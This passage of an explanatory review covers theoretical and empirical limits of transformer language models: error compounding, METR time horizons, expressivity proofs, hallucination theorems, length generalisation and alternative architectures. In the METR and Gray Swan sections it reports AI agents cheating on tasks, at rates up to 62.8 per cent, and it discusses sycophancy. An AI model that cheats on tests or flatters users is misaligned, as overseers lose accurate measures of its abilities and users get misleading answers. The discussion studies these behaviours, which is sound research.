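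With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.005 per cent. In a post about the argument, LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require non-autoregressive models.

The algebra is fine, as Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The dispute is about two premises, that every token carries the same independent risk and that a model can't recover from a mistake. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

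The risk of error varies between tokens, since many words follow almost automatically from the ones before. If an answer of 10,000 tokens contains only ten real decisions, each with a 1 per cent risk, it has about a 90 per cent chance of being correct.

Correcting mistakes can matter even more. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 0.1 per cent of the steps in a long calculation, but has a 10 per cent chance at each later step of noticing and correcting it. The chance that its current result is wrong then levels off at about 1 per cent as the calculation gets longer.

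Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested these premises. They also point out that the formula has an optimistic side. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore extends the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

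In the experiment, each model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

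To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. With only right answers in the history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. So the errors were not independent, but here the dependence made the models do worse than LeCun's formula implies.

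The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context helped.

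They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions to reach 2,176. These models were still autoregressive, so the improvement didn't require the design change LeCun had called for.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, drops the assumption of independence and argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, and that generating output token by token lowers that ceiling at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated. Part of the shortfall comes from missing context, which a user can supply, and part from ambiguity in the task.

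### The record on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in time a skilled person would need, for a model to succeed at it half the time. Wikipedia lists GPT-4, released the same month as LeCun's talk, at 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026, at 14.5 hours. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, this task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

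These figures allow a rough check of LeCun's formula. If a single constant error rate applied to all tasks, a model would succeed half the time on tasks 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80 per cent of the time, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1. For Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent length was 1 hour and 3 minutes, so the ratio was nearly 14. Its success rate fell much more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Either the model recovers from some of its mistakes, or the tasks differ so much in difficulty that no single error rate describes them, but the ratio alone can't show which.

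By 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the latest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that these models failed relatively few of its tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated in some runs. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

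Mathematical proofs are a harsher test, because one false step invalidates the whole. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, with a version that the Lean program can check (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). With a checker, a model doesn't have to write a long proof without making a mistake. If it gets a difficult step right only 10 per cent of the time, 50 independent attempts give it a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one success, and the checker identifies which attempt worked. A finished proof is therefore weak evidence of the error rate per token, but it does show that long, correct outputs are possible without making that rate tiny.

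In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) made a broader forecast, arguing from scaling laws that raising the reliability of language models to scientific standards was "intractable by any reasonable measure". In mathematics, a model combined with a checker has met those standards. The forecast is harder to judge in fields where nothing can check an answer so completely.

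### What one pass can compute

A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however long the text is. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) investigated what transformers cannot compute because of this limit. One test case was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer.

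Hahn first considered hard attention, where each head attends only to the token with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the digits in the right way can then stop the model's output from depending on almost all the others, so the model must get some long rows wrong. The result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. Because of attention dilution, changing one digit changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the length of the row. As rows get longer, the final vectors for even and odd rows therefore become more similar, and the model's confidence falls towards chance.

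However, a transformer can be perfectly accurate even when its confidence is low. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it solved parity at any length, and confirmed this on rows of up to 1,000 digits. At that length, the transformer gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.5000005. They then added normalisation, which can enlarge tiny differences, and showed that this could raise the confidence as high as they liked. Hahn's proof depends on small differences staying small within each layer, which is no longer guaranteed if normalisation omits the small constant that software normally adds for numerical stability.

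But when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity, the models failed to learn it. The hand-built version shows that suitable weights exist, so the models failed because training did not find them. Hahn had also been careful about the practical implications, noting that for any maximum input length, some transformer handles every input up to that length correctly.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit closer to everyday use, and presented it as a possible root cause of hallucination. They studied function composition, which means looking up one fact in order to look up another. A prompt might list the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and ask for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

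H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of each head's output and p is the number of bits used for each number.

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Xavier has the question about John, Grace has the list of mothers, and Faye has the list of professions. An attention output is one sum over the tokens divided by another, so Faye can add up her tokens' contributions and send Xavier the totals, which take d + 1 numbers per head. But Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to cover everybody's profession. With n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits. If the message is shorter, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right.

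For a layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the limit begins to apply at about 10,000 people. The guaranteed minimum error rate is only 0.2 per cent at that point, but it rises to 18 per cent for 20,000 people. Adding a second layer removes the limit, because the first layer can find John's mother and the second can look up her profession.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't hold for several layers. Their opening example is a model that got the birthday of Chopin's father wrong even though the prompt contained both necessary facts. The theorem can't explain that mistake, because it concerns one layer and thousands of facts. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar bound for one layer of a state-space model, which processes text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, so the bottleneck isn't unique to attention.

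Peng and colleagues have a different argument for models with any fixed number of layers. A computer can simulate one pass of such a model with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. If a widely accepted conjecture about memory is true, that much memory isn't enough for some problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. The argument doesn't establish how long the text must be before a model fails, and Peng and colleagues describe such results as "mere warnings".

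### Writing the steps down

These limits apply to models that answer immediately. A model can instead write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. Every token it writes becomes part of its input and gives it another pass through all the layers. For parity, it could write the running result after each digit. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1 this gives "odd, odd, even, odd", and each step needs only the previous result and the next digit.

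Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. The table gives their results for an input of length n, assuming standard conjectures about which complexity classes differ.

| Written steps | What the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, problems that suit a fixed number of parallel rounds | Adding a list of numbers |
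| About log n | At most problems that need logarithmic memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | At least every task that needs to track a fixed number of states | Following a ball under five cups through n swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in such a number of steps | Solving a system of linear equations |

To prove what the steps add, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Attention retrieves whatever the machine last wrote at its current location. The construction uses idealised attention and slightly generalised normalisation. Like the hand-built parity model, it shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

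The number of reasoning steps still limits which problems a transformer can solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that slightly more steps always allow a transformer to solve additional problems. For example, with an input of length n, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n.

The experiments of Sinha and colleagues broadly agree with this. Without written steps, the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. But adding a list of numbers is within TC⁰, so a transformer can in theory do it in a single pass. The limit of six must have come from something else, such as what these models had learned.

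### Hallucination by definition

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to have proved that no language model can be free of hallucination. Using Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, they list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
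|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question must instead differ from those of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. This version requires questions with more than two possible answers.

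The conclusion depends on an unusually broad definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any failure to match a computable function, meaning one that some program could calculate. This definition would also apply to a pocket calculator, which can't calculate every computable function. One of their examples is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, and few users would call an incomplete list a hallucination.

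Xu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the invented publications and wrong birthdays that users complain about. They also exempt models that receive outside knowledge, for instance from a search engine or database, and models that never answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and points out that it doesn't depend on the architecture, the training procedure or the prompt. We therefore can't use it to learn anything specific about transformers or to explain why one model hallucinates more than another.

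A model can also be wrong infinitely often but very rarely. A model that failed on every question longer than a million pages would make infinitely many mistakes, but nobody would see them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model fails on the same fixed truth, and still argues that the probability of hallucination can be negligible. The statistical account of hallucination is more useful here because it estimates how often a model will be wrong.

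### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

Theory has been much better at predicting which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will still solve on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connected this ability to C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs mostly count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts.

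If a task has a C-RASP program, their theorem guarantees success under an idealised form of training. For large enough n, a model that fits all inputs up to length n/2 and is as simple as possible by a particular measure will also be correct on inputs up to length n. The theorem covers models with no positional encoding or with a learned vector for each position. The prediction that models will fail on tasks without a C-RASP program is supported only by experiments.

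Copying a text has a suitable program only if no word occurs twice. The model can then find the last word it wrote in the original text and copy the word that follows. If "the" occurs twenty times, the model can't use this rule to tell which "the" it has just copied. Parity also lacks a suitable program, which is consistent with training having failed in Chiang and Cholak's experiments.

Later tests have supported the theory. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns with C-RASP programs and declined with length for the others, regardless of the random starting weights. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account known, but notes that no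 general procedure can calculate how long the training examples must be.

These tests used models trained on a single task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) checked the predictions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters were repeated. They were poor at finding the character next to the first occurrence of another, although this task has a C-RASP program. They were also better at finding the character to the right of a given one than to the left, although the theory treats both directions alike. Veitsman and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since predicting text mostly involves finding what comes next.

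The predicted weakness did appear in longer texts. When the models copied 500-token paragraphs (approximately) of meaningless Latin-like text, their mistakes mostly began after tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places in the original. Further training on the retrieval tasks removed the difference between left and right, but only where the theory guaranteed that the skill would extend to longer inputs.

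## What happens to the failures when the architecture changes

If a property of the transformer's design causes a failure, a transformer without that property should fail less often, and other kinds of model should not fail in that way at all. Engineers have built many such models, mostly to make language models cheaper or more accurate, so they have usually measured prediction error, benchmark scores and retrieval from long texts. They have hardly ever measured instruction drift or sycophancy.

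### Taking away the attention sink

A sink absorbs the attention of heads that have nothing relevant to retrieve. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added another way for a head to contribute nothing. They multiply the head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X holds the normalised residual streams, W is a trained matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If a head's output is (3, 2) and the gates are 0.1 and 0, the gated output is (0.3, 0).

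They compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values instead | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that stay above one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

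Separate gates removed nearly the whole sink and lowered perplexity more than extra heads or other added parameters did. But the gates in the last row left the sink almost intact and still gave nearly half the improvement in perplexity, so the sink can't have been the only problem. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which separates two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

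Gating the values cut the largest numbers in the residual stream from about 1,050 to 125 on average, yet the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention. This complicates the explanation by Yona and colleagues, who traced attention sinks in Llama 2 to very large vectors.

For long texts, the benefit of gating depended on how the researchers had extended the model's range. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ordinary and gated models scored 79.5 and 79.8 at that length on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. The researchers then used YaRN to stretch both models to 128,000 tokens, where they scored 31.7 and 58.8. But stretching had also lowered the scores at 32,000 tokens, to 37.9 for the ordinary model and 72.9 for the gated one, so it accounted for most of the ordinary model's decline at 128,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks may do no harm within the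 length a model was trained for, which would make them a poor explanation for a chatbot that overlooks a sentence in an ordinary document.

### Sharper attention in longer texts

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, changed the formula to counter dilution. For a text of n tokens, the weight for a score zᵢ becomes

n^(s·zᵢ) / Σⱼ n^(s·zⱼ)

where s is a trained number for each head. This is the same as multiplying every score by s · log n before an ordinary softmax. Suppose one token scores 3 and all the others score −2. The ordinary softmax gives that token 13 per cent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.15 per cent in one of 100,000. With s = 0.43, the new formula gives it more than 99.9 per cent in both.

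The logarithm came partly from an experiment in which Nakanishi let a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. The result fits the threshold that Chen and colleagues derived for artificial vectors, although it comes from one small model.

In the retrieval test, the models had to give a seven-digit number that the text had linked to a city. All the models had trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The ordinary model failed on all but short texts, while the one with the new formula stayed fairly accurate at about ten times its training length. Nakanishi also measured how much attention each model gave to the number in 100 trials, and successful retrieval usually coincided with high attention. Few studies of dilution measure attention and behaviour together.

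However, the comparison put the ordinary model at some disadvantage. Before testing, Nakanishi increased a setting of the rotary encoding 50-fold without further training, and this alone made the ordinary model worse on short texts. The new formula may therefore have done better partly because it tolerates that change.

Another version, with an extra trained constant, had the lowest prediction error (loss) during training but was much worse at retrieval. So a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a particular failure has become rarer, which matters because loss is often the main evidence for a new design.

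### Subtracting attention, and averaging it

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, compute two attention matrices per head and subtract one from the other:

[softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)] V

The idea is that both matrices contain the same background attention to irrelevant tokens, and the subtraction cancels it. Suppose the first matrix gives the answer 10 per cent of the attention, the second gives it 2 per cent, and λ is 0.8. The subtraction leaves 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.084 for the answer and 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.116 for everything else, so the answer's share of the total rises from 10 to 42 per cent. A normalisation step restores the size of the output. The method resembles the repair by Nait Saada and colleagues, who subtracted 1/T from every weight to remove the spectral gap.

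The models ranged from 830 million to 13 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the architectural change raised the share of attention on an answer at the end of the text from 9 to 40 per cent. When the model had to retrieve two of six numbers in the text, accuracy rose from 55 to 85 per cent. In texts of up to 64,000 tokens, accuracy improved most when the answer was in the first half, so the change also reduced a position bias.

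Ye and colleagues also tested hallucination, which is unusual for a paper about a new architecture. The models were given documents that contained the correct facts, and the table shows the percentage of their outputs that GPT-4o judged accurate and free of hallucinations. The first three datasets are for summarization and the others are for question answering.

| Model | XSum | CNN/DM | MultiNews | Qasper | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
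|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44 | 32 | 42 | 28 | 36 | 29 |
| Differential | 53 | 41 | 61 | 39 | 46 | 36 |

Each figure comes from only 100 samples, so a nine-point gap on one dataset could be luck, but six gaps in the same direction are less likely to be. The more serious problem is that the differential model predicts text better in general. A version with 6.8 billion parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with about 11 billion, and a larger ordinary model might also hallucinate less. Comparing two models with equal prediction error would show whether the change in attention has a separate effect on hallucination.

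Outsiders couldn't easily run that comparison. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that the original weights weren't public, so its researchers had to train their own version.

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, object that subtraction can go too far, since 41 per cent of the differential model's weights on the opening token were negative. Their design splits each head's queries and keys into S shorter pieces and averages the scores:

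softmax((1/S) Σₛ QₛKₛᵀ) V

This formula is close to ordinary attention. When S = 8, the dot products of the eight short pieces add up to the dot product of the full vectors, so with the usual scaling the formula gives an ordinary score divided by √8. An ordinary model could produce the same scores with smaller weights. The rotary encoding may make a difference if the model applies it to each piece separately.

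In models with 1.2 billion parameters, using this formula in the upper half of the layers raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 47.2 to 48.9. About a quarter of the gain came from MMLU, where the score rose from 23.1, below the 25 expected from guessing, to 26.9. The attention matrices in the last three layers had a higher rank than the ordinary model's in 62 to 93 per cent of samples. Kobyzev and colleagues describe this as less rank collapse, but they did not measure the token vectors, which can stay distinct even when an attention matrix has rank 1.

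### Models that carry a memory instead

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, have no softmax and no attention matrix. They read a text in order and keep a memory, or state, of fixed size. At each token the state changes by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + new information from token t

where hₜ is the state and the entries of Aₜ, all between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old state survives. Mamba computes Aₜ from the current token, so it can learn to keep some things longer than others.

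Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that a token's influence within one state space layer fades at least exponentially with distance. The upper limit on that influence depends on the largest entry of Aₜ, the matrix that determines how much of the layer's state carries over from one token to the next. If that entry is 0.99, the limit falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. If it is 0.9999, the limit is still at 90 per cent after 1,000 tokens, so the theorem barely restricts influence at that distance. But measurements in Mamba models of several sizes showed exponential fading before and throughout training.

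An image classification experiment gives a clear comparison with transformers. The models read each small picture as a row of 1,024 pixels. The researchers then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels. The table shows the models' accuracy; guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Model | Intact | First pixels noisy | Last pixels noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |

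On the same task with the same pictures, the transformer depended more on the beginning of the input, while Mamba depended almost entirely on the end. This is good evidence that architecture can influence position bias, at least outside language.

The evidence from language is less clear. When a long document contained one odd statement, Mistral 7B retrieved it equally well from any position, while Codestral, a Mamba model of similar size, did worse when the statement was near the beginning. But Codestral specialises in computer code, so the two models differed in training as well as architecture.

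Wang and colleagues also prove that state-space layers make tokens more alike as the network gets deeper, so oversmoothing doesn't require a softmax. Their remedy fixes one entry of Aₜ at 1, which preserves old information, and another at 0, which blocks mixing. This improved recall on an artificial task and helped models benefit more from added depth.

### Finding a number in a phone book

In *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), two Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got worse at looking up a number in a phone book as the book got longer, even when the name to look up came first. Mamba's poor retrieval is usually attributed to its fixed memory filling up, but memory size shouldn't have mattered much here because the models needed to keep only one number.

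Putting the word "target" in front of the correct entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues looked at the gates that control how strongly each token changes the state. They copied the gate values for the correct number's ten digits from a run with the word into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the word, and copying in the other direction removed the advantage.

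The model evidently had room for the number but identified it as relevant too late. A simple classifier could pick out the right entry from the model's vectors within one or two layers when the extra word was present, but only after nearly ten when it was absent. The gates reflected the difference several layers later still, when the model had already passed some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the design or the training caused the delay, so even here a plausible architectural explanation turned out to be incomplete.

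Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, traced another failure to a single component. Before the state-space step, Mamba blends each token with its neighbours, using weights that depend on their order, so "1 2 3" and "3 2 1" produce different blends. Small Mamba models had trouble matching a sequence with its reverse, which transformers did easily. Adding a path around the blending step, with positional encoding, greatly improved the results. The sequences were artificial, but explanations of transformer failures need this kind of test, which changes the suspected component and measures the failure itself.

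### The same mistake for different reasons

A transformer and a Mamba model can both return the wrong phone number from a list in the prompt. A transformer with full attention still has the vectors for every entry available, so it may fail because it gives too little attention to the right one. The Mamba model may not have stored the right number properly in its state. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could not tell which fault had occurred.

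*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports position bias in a model without attention, with advantages for both early and late items. Salvatore and colleagues compare the U-shape in language models with human memory, where the beginning and end of a list are also easiest to recall. Different mechanisms can produce the same curve, so the path-counting theory could still be right about transformers, but the curve alone is weak evidence for it.

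A failure that appears in both kinds of model could also have a shared cause outside the architecture, such as their training data. This seems likely for some hallucinations, because no architecture can supply a person's birthday missing from that data.

### Hallucination and sycophancy in other designs

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of hallucination across architectures. It covers transformers, recurrent models such as Mamba, and hybrids that combine attention with recurrence, ranging in size from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Across 20 tasks, neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more overall.

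Individual tasks did show differences. PopQA contains questions about obscure facts. In MemoTrap, the model must complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, which tests whether it follows the instruction or recites the usual ending from memory. Higher scores are better.

| Transformer and alternative | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and FalconMamba | 17.5 and 0.7 | 38.9 and 58.8 |
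| Gemma 2 2B and RecurrentGemma 2B | 13.6 and 7.6 | 42.7 and 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B and RecurrentGemma 9B | 18.2 and 16.0 | 34.4 and 43.4 |

The alternative models recalled fewer obscure facts but followed the instruction more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models rely less on memorised text and more on the prompt. A simpler possibility is that a model of any architecture won't recite a proverb it hasn't memorised. FalconMamba's 0.7 may also partly reflect how it words its answers, because the test accepts only exact matches.

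The models in each pair also differed in their training. Three model families trained on about 300 billion tokens each, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent Mamba and Finch, did not show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues think these models had too little training for it to appear. Differences in training could also explain the pattern in the other models.

There is much less evidence about sycophancy in other architectures. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) included Falcon-H1R, a hybrid of transformer and Mamba, and looked for signs of sycophancy in its residual stream. A classifier that read the model's text did better than one that read the residual stream. The paper concludes that the hybrid stores information about sycophancy in its Mamba state, but it didn't examine that state. The result is little evidence of whether hybrids are less sycophantic than transformers.

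Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. They also hallucinate, even without the autoregressive generation that LeCun argued reliable models would have to abandon. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes failure modes specific to diffusion models, including hallucinations interleaved with other text. Many diffusion models still use transformer layers without the causal mask, so they can't be used to test what happens without attention.

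The most closely matched comparison is between two models that describe images. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares Dimple, a diffusion model, with LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model trained on the same data. Both scored 88 per cent on yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects were in a picture. But when describing pictures freely, Dimple invented objects more often, with an error rate of 30.14 per cent against 19.59 per cent for LLaVA-Next.

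Other comparisons are harder to interpret because some of the models were not trained from scratch. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) points out that the diffusion model LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream-7B began as an autoregressive model. If Dream shares a failure with ordinary language models, it may have inherited that failure from the autoregressive model.

### Transformers that behave differently

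Conversely, researchers can look for differences in behaviour among models with similar designs. The security startup Gray Swan found in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) that AI agents cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

If all these models are transformers, a property of every transformer can't by itself explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. A cause that acted equally in all of them could explain at most the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. A shared property could still matter in combination with something else, for instance by making some kinds of training more likely to produce cheating.

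The companies publish little about their designs, however, and some of these models may be hybrids, as were most of the 2026 releases that Tan and colleagues could classify. The models also differ in size, training data and post-training. The range in Gray Swan's results suggests that cheating isn't a fixed consequence of being a large language model, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from architecture and how much from training.

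Open models allow a stricter comparison. Yao and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, with the architecture unchanged, and found that caving to a user's objection mostly appeared after post-training.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains language models with different architectures on the same data, gives them the same post-training and then measures how they behave in conversation. The smallest such experiment would need four assistants, one for each combination of two architectures and two kinds of post-training. If changing the post-training altered sycophancy by 30 points and changing the architecture altered it by 2, developers would know to work on post-training first. Comparing all four assistants would also show whether an architecture is harmful only with a certain kind of post-training.

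The researchers would also have to train the models on the same tokens in the same order, keep parameter counts similar, and train each design from several random starting points to show how much behaviour varies by chance. They should also compare versions with equal prediction error, so that they don't mistake the effects of better language modelling for effects of the architecture. Post-training should begin with a fixed set of example answers, because reinforcement learning uses each model's own replies and would soon give the models different data.

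The explanations lead to different predictions for such models. If dilution causes instruction drift, Nakanishi's formula should reduce drift, especially in longer conversations. If sinks cause a failure, Qiu and colleagues' separate gates should reduce it much more than gates that stay above one half. If sycophancy comes mainly from the training data, it should hardly change with either change to the architecture.

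Some of the models and code needed to compare architectures already exist. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens and have released code and models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a hybrid relative of the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from successive training stages. A research group with a matched pair could skip the expensive pretraining, give both models the same short post-training, and count how many turns pass before each breaks a rule in its system prompt.
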